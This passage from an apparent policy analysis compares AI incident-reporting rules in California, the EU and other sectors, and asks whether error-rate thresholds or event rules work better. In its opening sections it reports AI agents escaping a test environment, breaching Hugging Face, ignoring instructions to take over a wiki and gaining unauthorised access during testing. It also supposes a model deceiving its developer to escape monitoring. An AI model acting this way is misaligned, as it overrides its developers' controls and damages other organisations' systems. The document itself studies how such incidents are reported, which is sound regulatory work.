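An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left OpenAI's test environment and were involved in the breach.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state definition arguably did not cover the breach. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the breach had caused no physical injury and little financial damage. The fourth requires deception. The agents had bypassed restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them, but it was unclear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide this. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skills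 on a specific task, not to see whether the models would attack a real company.

The hardest condition to satisfy was that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase this risk somewhat, and they thought the breach fell far short of the mass casualties or damage that the laws describe.

California also decided that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect.

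Arnold and Llerena mainly object that developers may need to investigate before they can tell whether a model deceived them or has become more dangerous, even though the purpose of a report is to produce that information. This is a serious weakness in a definition that combines several disputed conditions. A lower threshold for reporting would bring in more reports that turned out to be unimportant, but the burden on developers would be small because each report requires so little.

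In the EU, the case for reporting was stronger. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office and the public. They argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents of this kind may not be. The code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks supports their view that the breach was reportable. The main difficulty is that Article 3(49) requires a listed harm, so whether an incident like this is reportable depends largely on whether damage to a company's computer systems counts as serious harm to property.

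### Reports that companies may or may not owe

OpenAI also reported an earlier incident that is even harder to fit into the EU definition. In May 2026, thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German wiki. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted a report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

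Hennis argues that OpenAI may not have been required to report the wiki incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the agents filled a dormant wiki with chatter, which hardly amounts to serious harm to property. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event either. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report or which provision OpenAI had filed it under.

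A company can have good reasons to report an incident even when it is unsure whether it has to. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more about such incidents, and staying silent might have looked worse later.

In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Until the Commission or a court settles that question, companies will have considerable freedom to decide which incidents they report.

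### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face breach, and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

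Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research activities, and both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. But people familiar with the matter say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission could do so in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. A formal case might also help settle how far the Act covers unreleased models.

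### How metric alerts and legal definitions compare

The table applies the assistant's 2.5% error alert and the legal definitions to five events. The EU column assumes the Act covers the system or model, and the US column assumes the assistant runs on a frontier model.

| Event | Does the 2.5% alert fire? | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in the three states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate rises from 2% to 5%, but nobody suffers serious harm | Yes | No | No |
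| One user dies after following fatal advice | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A filter blocks a fatal dose before the user sees it | No | No | No |
| The model breaks into another company's systems and does limited damage | No | Disputed | Probably not |
| The model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which materially increases catastrophic risk | No | Only if a listed harm follows | Yes, unless a test was designed to elicit it |

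In these examples, the alert fires only for the event that no law requires the operator to report. A broad decline can also cause serious harm, and the alert may then lead engineers to it. If they find that one of the extra errors put a patient in hospital, the operator becomes aware of a serious incident and the EU reporting deadline starts to run. The alert helps the operator comply, but the law requires the report because the patient was hospitalized.

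This arrangement gives operators a reason not to look hard for incidents. An operator that searches all its traffic for dangerous answers will find more incidents, and so have more to report, than one that watches only the average error rate. The code of practice partly corrects this by requiring companies to look for incidents in outside sources. In the three states, the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred, so a developer with weak monitoring may never have to report.

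## Could a metric threshold define a reportable incident?

A legislator could require a company to report whenever its system's error rate exceeds a set value. Regulators of medical devices, banks and telephone networks use numerical thresholds in their reporting rules. These rules suggest that a metric threshold suits failures that are common and individually minor, provided companies have a separate duty to report severe events.

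### The case for a number

Companies can exploit a vague reporting duty. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how car manufacturers responded when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents they had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered in misleading language and insisted that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the exact issues the regulator had identified.

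A rule such as "report if more than 2.5% of answers are wrong for a week" leaves less room for argument than California's law, which requires someone to decide whether a model deceived its developer or made a catastrophe materially more likely.

A regulator could also check the number. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, favours letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. A metric suits this approach, but the logs contain only the assistant's answers, so someone still has to judge whether they were right. With 10,000 randomly chosen and correctly labelled answers, an inspector could estimate an error rate of about 2% to within 0.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to enforce a 2.5% threshold.

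A metric can also reveal harm that no single victim could demonstrate. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to screen 100,000 applications a month, and an update raises the number it wrongly refuses from 2,000 to 3,000. An applicant may be able to prove that a refusal was wrong, but not that the update caused it, because two thirds of the 3,000 would probably have been refused anyway. Only the total shows that the update harmed about 1,000 people a month. Sidhu and colleagues cite a similar argument for reporting minor incidents, which can look insignificant one at a time but add up to severe harm.

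### How a company could stay below the threshold

A threshold on the average would miss most rare severe failures, because ten fatal answers in a million barely change the average. A company that controls the calculation could also stay below the threshold without making its system safer.

An operator could lower its error rate by changing what it counts. Suppose an AI assistant makes 25,000 errors in a million requests, an error rate of 2.5%. If the operator also counts 250,000 greetings and other trivial messages that the assistant always handles correctly, the rate falls to 2%, though just as many people get wrong answers.

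The baseline matters just as much. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that operators recalibrate their detection thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes. This is good advice for engineering alerts, but a legal threshold that moved with the baseline could miss a slow decline. If operators had to report only a rise of 0.5 points over the previous quarter, the error rate could climb by 0.4 points every quarter, from 2% to 3.6% in a year, without triggering a report. A law could prevent this by fixing the baseline at release and requiring the regulator's consent to change it.

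A reporting duty can also discourage better monitoring. Suppose the assistant's true error rate is 4%, but its monitor catches only half the errors and so measures 2%. A better monitor that caught 90% would measure 3.6% and trigger a report, even though the assistant had not changed. The operator would have a legal reason to keep the worse monitor. Sidhu and colleagues propose that operators document how many missed failures and false alarms they will tolerate. A regulator could also plant known bad answers in the data to measure how many the monitor catches.

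The same threshold can also mean different things for different systems. A 2% error rate is worse for an assistant that answers medical questions than for one that suggests film titles. Companies can count errors per answer, per conversation or per user, and the resulting rates can differ widely, as they did for Anthropic's routing error. A regulator would need separate definitions for different uses, and would have to revise them as products changed.

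Even a precise reporting rule can have a loophole. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

### Trend reports for medical devices

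The closest existing model for a metric-based reporting duty is the trend report, which Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires for medical devices, including AI software that qualifies as a medical device. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious events if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks to health or safety.

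Casus Consulting, which advises device companies, gives the example of an adhesive patch that starts causing more skin rashes than its documentation predicts. No single rash would justify an urgent report, but a large increase could mean the patch's risks now outweigh its benefits. A trend can also involve severity, as when an eye device that used to cause mild irritation begins to scratch the cornea.

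The manufacturer compares events with the frequency or severity it predicted in its technical documentation. It also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and must specify them in its surveillance plan. These choices can decide whether a report is due. A company that expects 100 rashes a quarter would report at about 118 if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, or at about 133 if it accepts only a 0.1% chance. A longer observation period lets the company detect smaller increases but delays the report.

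Draft guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), limits this freedom somewhat by calling for manufacturers to document their threshold values in the risk analysis and to count events worldwide. Counting worldwide would help with AI services too, since a failure too rare to stand out in one country might be noticeable across all of them.

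Statistical significance would be a poor filter for a large AI service. The assistant normally makes about 600,000 errors in a month of 30 million requests, with a standard deviation of about 770. An increase of 1,300 errors would be statistically significant at the 5% level but would raise the error rate only from 2% to 2.004%. Whether an increase is reportable would therefore depend mainly on the condition about benefits and risks, which requires judgement.

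The rules for diagnostic tests are an even closer match, because these tests are expected to give some wrong results. Their manufacturers must state how well a test performs and report a significant increase in "expected erroneous results". An AI company could likewise state that 98% of its model's answers are correct and have to file a report when accuracy falls well below that.

But this approach has a dangerous exception for serious incidents that are expected side effects, if the documentation describes and quantifies them. Manufacturers do not have to report these incidents individually. Under trend reporting, they must report them only if they become significantly more common. This may be reasonable for an implant with a known infection rate, but an AI company could try to avoid reporting individual deaths by documenting fatal advice as an expected error that occurs once in a million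 answers.

To prevent misuse of this exception, Article 87 of the European Union's device law requires a manufacturer that leaves an incident to trend reporting to explain why, and the authority can demand a full report if it disagrees. A simpler rule for AI would require companies to report every death to which their system probably contributed, however accurately they had predicted it.

A trend report also needs a baseline, which a new kind of failure does not have. Under the MDCG draft, manufacturers should report a new type of event individually if it is serious. Otherwise, they should analyse it and add it to the risk file, after which it counts as expected and they can track its frequency. Separating new failures from expected ones would work well for AI too, because engineers often learn more from the first case of a new failure than from the hundredth.

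In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the condition about unacceptable risks, so a significant effect on the balance of benefits and risks would be enough. The proposal would also give manufacturers up to 30 days to report most serious incidents, instead of 15. A European Parliament committee has backed a largely unchanged version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The UK Government expects the EU to adopt the proposal in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum*.

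### Size thresholds in finance and telecoms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to report major technology incidents. Under the classification rules adopted in 2024, an incident must affect a critical service to be major. It must also either involve malicious access that could lead to data loss, or meet at least two of several criteria. These include:

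- affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients
- lasting more than 24 hours, or interrupting a critical service for more than two hours
- affecting two or more EU countries
- causing costs and losses of more than €100,000

DORA can catch some rare failures that an error rate would miss, because its criteria cover cost and duration as well as the number of customers affected. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and its AI assistant tells ten of them to transfer their savings to a fraudster. Each loses €20,000. Only 0.001% of customers are affected, but together they lose €200,000. If the fault also lasted more than a day and affected a critical service, the bank would have to report it. If each customer had lost €5,000 instead, the total would be €50,000 and the bank might not have to report it, even if some of them had lost all their savings.

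In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission measures telephone outages in user-minutes, the number of users potentially affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. Under rules from 2004, a carrier must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that could affect 30,000 users for 30 minutes qualifies, as does one that could affect 10,000 users for 90 minutes.

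This works well for outages because network equipment can record when a line fails. But if a million users lost service for 29 minutes, the carrier would not have to report the outage under this rule, even though 29 million user-minutes is 32 times the threshold. The rules also make an exception for severity, so an outage can be reportable however few user-minutes it affects if the equipment that routes emergency calls to the right call centre cannot process them for at least 30 minutes. The Commission treats the reports as confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many serious outages the thresholds miss.

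### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration uses an event rule for automated vehicles. Under its order as amended in June 2025, if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, companies must report certain crashes within five days, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report many of the less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly.

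The company only has to decide whether the software was in use, not whether it caused the crash. This avoids the main weakness of California's AI law, which is that a company has to investigate before it reports. Because of the 30-second window, a company must also report a crash if the system switched itself off just before impact.

The rule does not guarantee that companies report honestly. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but initially left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator also cannot tell from crash counts which company's vehicles are safer unless it knows how far each fleet has driven.

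An AI company would find this kind of rule harder to follow. A car's sensors usually register a crash, but a chatbot company seldom learns what a user did after a conversation. If someone dies after following the chatbot's advice, the company may find out only from a relative, a doctor or a journalist.

### Near misses and voluntary reports

Collecting near misses is one way to learn about dangerous failures sooner. In *AI Incidents*, a report for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose requiring companies to report near misses as well as incidents that cause harm. They count an event as a near miss if someone intercepted the harm or it failed to occur by chance. Their example is an autonomous car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. The crash rule would not require a company to report this.

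They would leave reporting voluntary for hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. An untested model that might recommend fatal doses would be a hazard. If it recommended one and the user checked with a pharmacist before acting on it, that would be a near miss.

Wei and Heim also consider near misses valuable, though they note that reporting them is usually voluntary. They cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

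A duty to report every near miss could produce a lot of paperwork. If an AI assistant recommends ten fatal doses a day and nearly all users ignore them, the operator would owe about 3,650 reports a year for one fault. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can overwhelm a reporting system. To reduce the load, the operator could report the first near miss of a new kind in detail, then send a regular count, with a trend report if the count rose sharply.

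Voluntary reporting systems can collect information that companies have no duty to report, but they depend on trust. NASA runs one for American aviation. It removes names from reports, and the aviation regulator usually cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar system. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as readily as airlines, partly because AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information.

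There is some evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because they deterred unsafe practices. However, data breaches are easier to define than bad AI answers.

Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate reporting systems, because learning usually requires protecting the people who report, while accountability may require punishing them. An AI company might face penalties for hiding a death but not for promptly reporting a near miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly describes adverse event reporting as a way to warn users, inform future rules and develop better practices.

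### One failure or many

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or several, but don't settle it. The answer can determine whether a company has to report at all, or whether an authority gets one report or thousands.

Suppose the assistant gives fatal advice ten times a day for 173 days before anyone notices, while the operator releases a new version every week. Counting each recommendation gives 1,730 incidents, counting each version gives about 25, and counting the underlying fault gives one. If a law applies only above a certain number of deaths per incident, counting each death as a separate incident could keep a company below that number indefinitely.

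Under DORA, incidents that are too small to be major on their own count together as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria for a major incident. This stops a company from avoiding a report by dividing one large failure into many small ones. However, the company may not know that two failures share a cause until it has investigated both.

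A sensible approach for AI would be to open one file at the first severe event and add later events that seem to share its cause. Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template would support this, because it gives each incident an identifier that links the initial, follow-up and final reports. Reporters also mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, so they do not have to wait for certainty. The file should still list each person harmed, since counting it only as one incident would hide the scale of the failure.

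Agents make this harder, because one may delegate work to another or act on something it stored days earlier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, proposes a preliminary scheme for reporting security incidents involving agents. It concludes that many such incidents will remain hard to understand or prevent unless reports cover the agents' autonomy, delegation, memory and interactions. An error rate measures none of these. The paper also warns that attackers could target the reporting process. If a rule relied on thumbs-down ratings, for example, a coordinated group could force a company to file reports by rating good answers badly.

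### Three designs compared

The proposals mostly use numbers to describe an incident after someone has identified it. Dixon and Frase include frequency and the number of people exposed among the factors that determine severity. Sidhu and colleagues suggest recording error rates as one measure of an incident's extent. They also note disagreement over how much companies should have to report, since a wider duty means more work for companies and authorities. The Carnegie report lists how to triage incident information among California's early choices in implementing its law.

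None of these sources tests a metric rule against an event rule. The table does so for the four failures described at the start, using three invented designs:

- **Metric threshold:** the company reports if the error rate stays at least 0.5 percentage points above a fixed baseline for a week, either overall or in any group it records.
- **Event rule:** the company reports each case in which its system probably contributed to a death or serious injury, and the first near miss of each kind.
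- **Both:** the company follows the event rule for severe cases and sends a less urgent trend report when the metric crosses its threshold.

| Failure | Metric threshold | Event rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes a customer-service assistant give padded, outdated answers in 1 of 20 conversations | Reported, if graders count these answers as errors, because the rate rises by about 5 points | Not reported, because nobody comes close to serious harm | Trend report, because the decline is broad but not urgent |
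| A speech recogniser makes five times as many errors for a dialect spoken by 2% of users | Reported only if the company records the dialect and the gap is new | Reported only if an error causes or nearly causes serious harm, for example in an emergency call | Reported if either condition is met, but an old gap with no severe case is still missed |
| A health chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one user in a million | Not reported, because the rate rises by only 0.0001 points | Reported once someone finds a case, even if the user did not take the dose | Event report, because the metric adds nothing unless the fault also causes many milder errors |
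| A companion chatbot's users gradually stop seeing their friends | Not reported, because users rate the conversations highly | Not reported unless it leads to an event such as a suicide attempt | Usually missed, because neither rule covers isolation itself |

Suppose the speech recogniser's normal error rate is 2% and its rate for the dialect is 10%. The overall rate is then only 2.16%, so the company has to break down the results to see the problem. If the recogniser has performed this badly on the dialect since release, the baseline already includes the gap and the metric shows no increase. A law could also set a maximum gap between groups, but the company would still need to know which users speak the dialect.

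The combined design catches more than either rule alone but produces more reports. A regulator could keep the work manageable by requiring reports of severe events within days and reports of trends every three months. It could also limit trend reports to uses where many small errors can do real damage, such as welfare decisions or medical advice. There is little reason to report that a shopping assistant's answers have become longer.

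Combining the rules still leaves companies with an incentive to monitor poorly, but independent reports would help expose those that do. Aviation has several overlapping systems for reporting collisions with wildlife, and a study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that these systems capture 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. If hospitals and families reported several deaths linked to a chatbot while its operator reported none, the regulator would have good reason to inspect the operator's monitoring.

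Outside reports are also the best chance of catching the harm that both rules miss. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. If someone withdrew into conversations with a companion chatbot, their friends could then report the withdrawal without having to show that an error rate had risen or that anyone had been injured.
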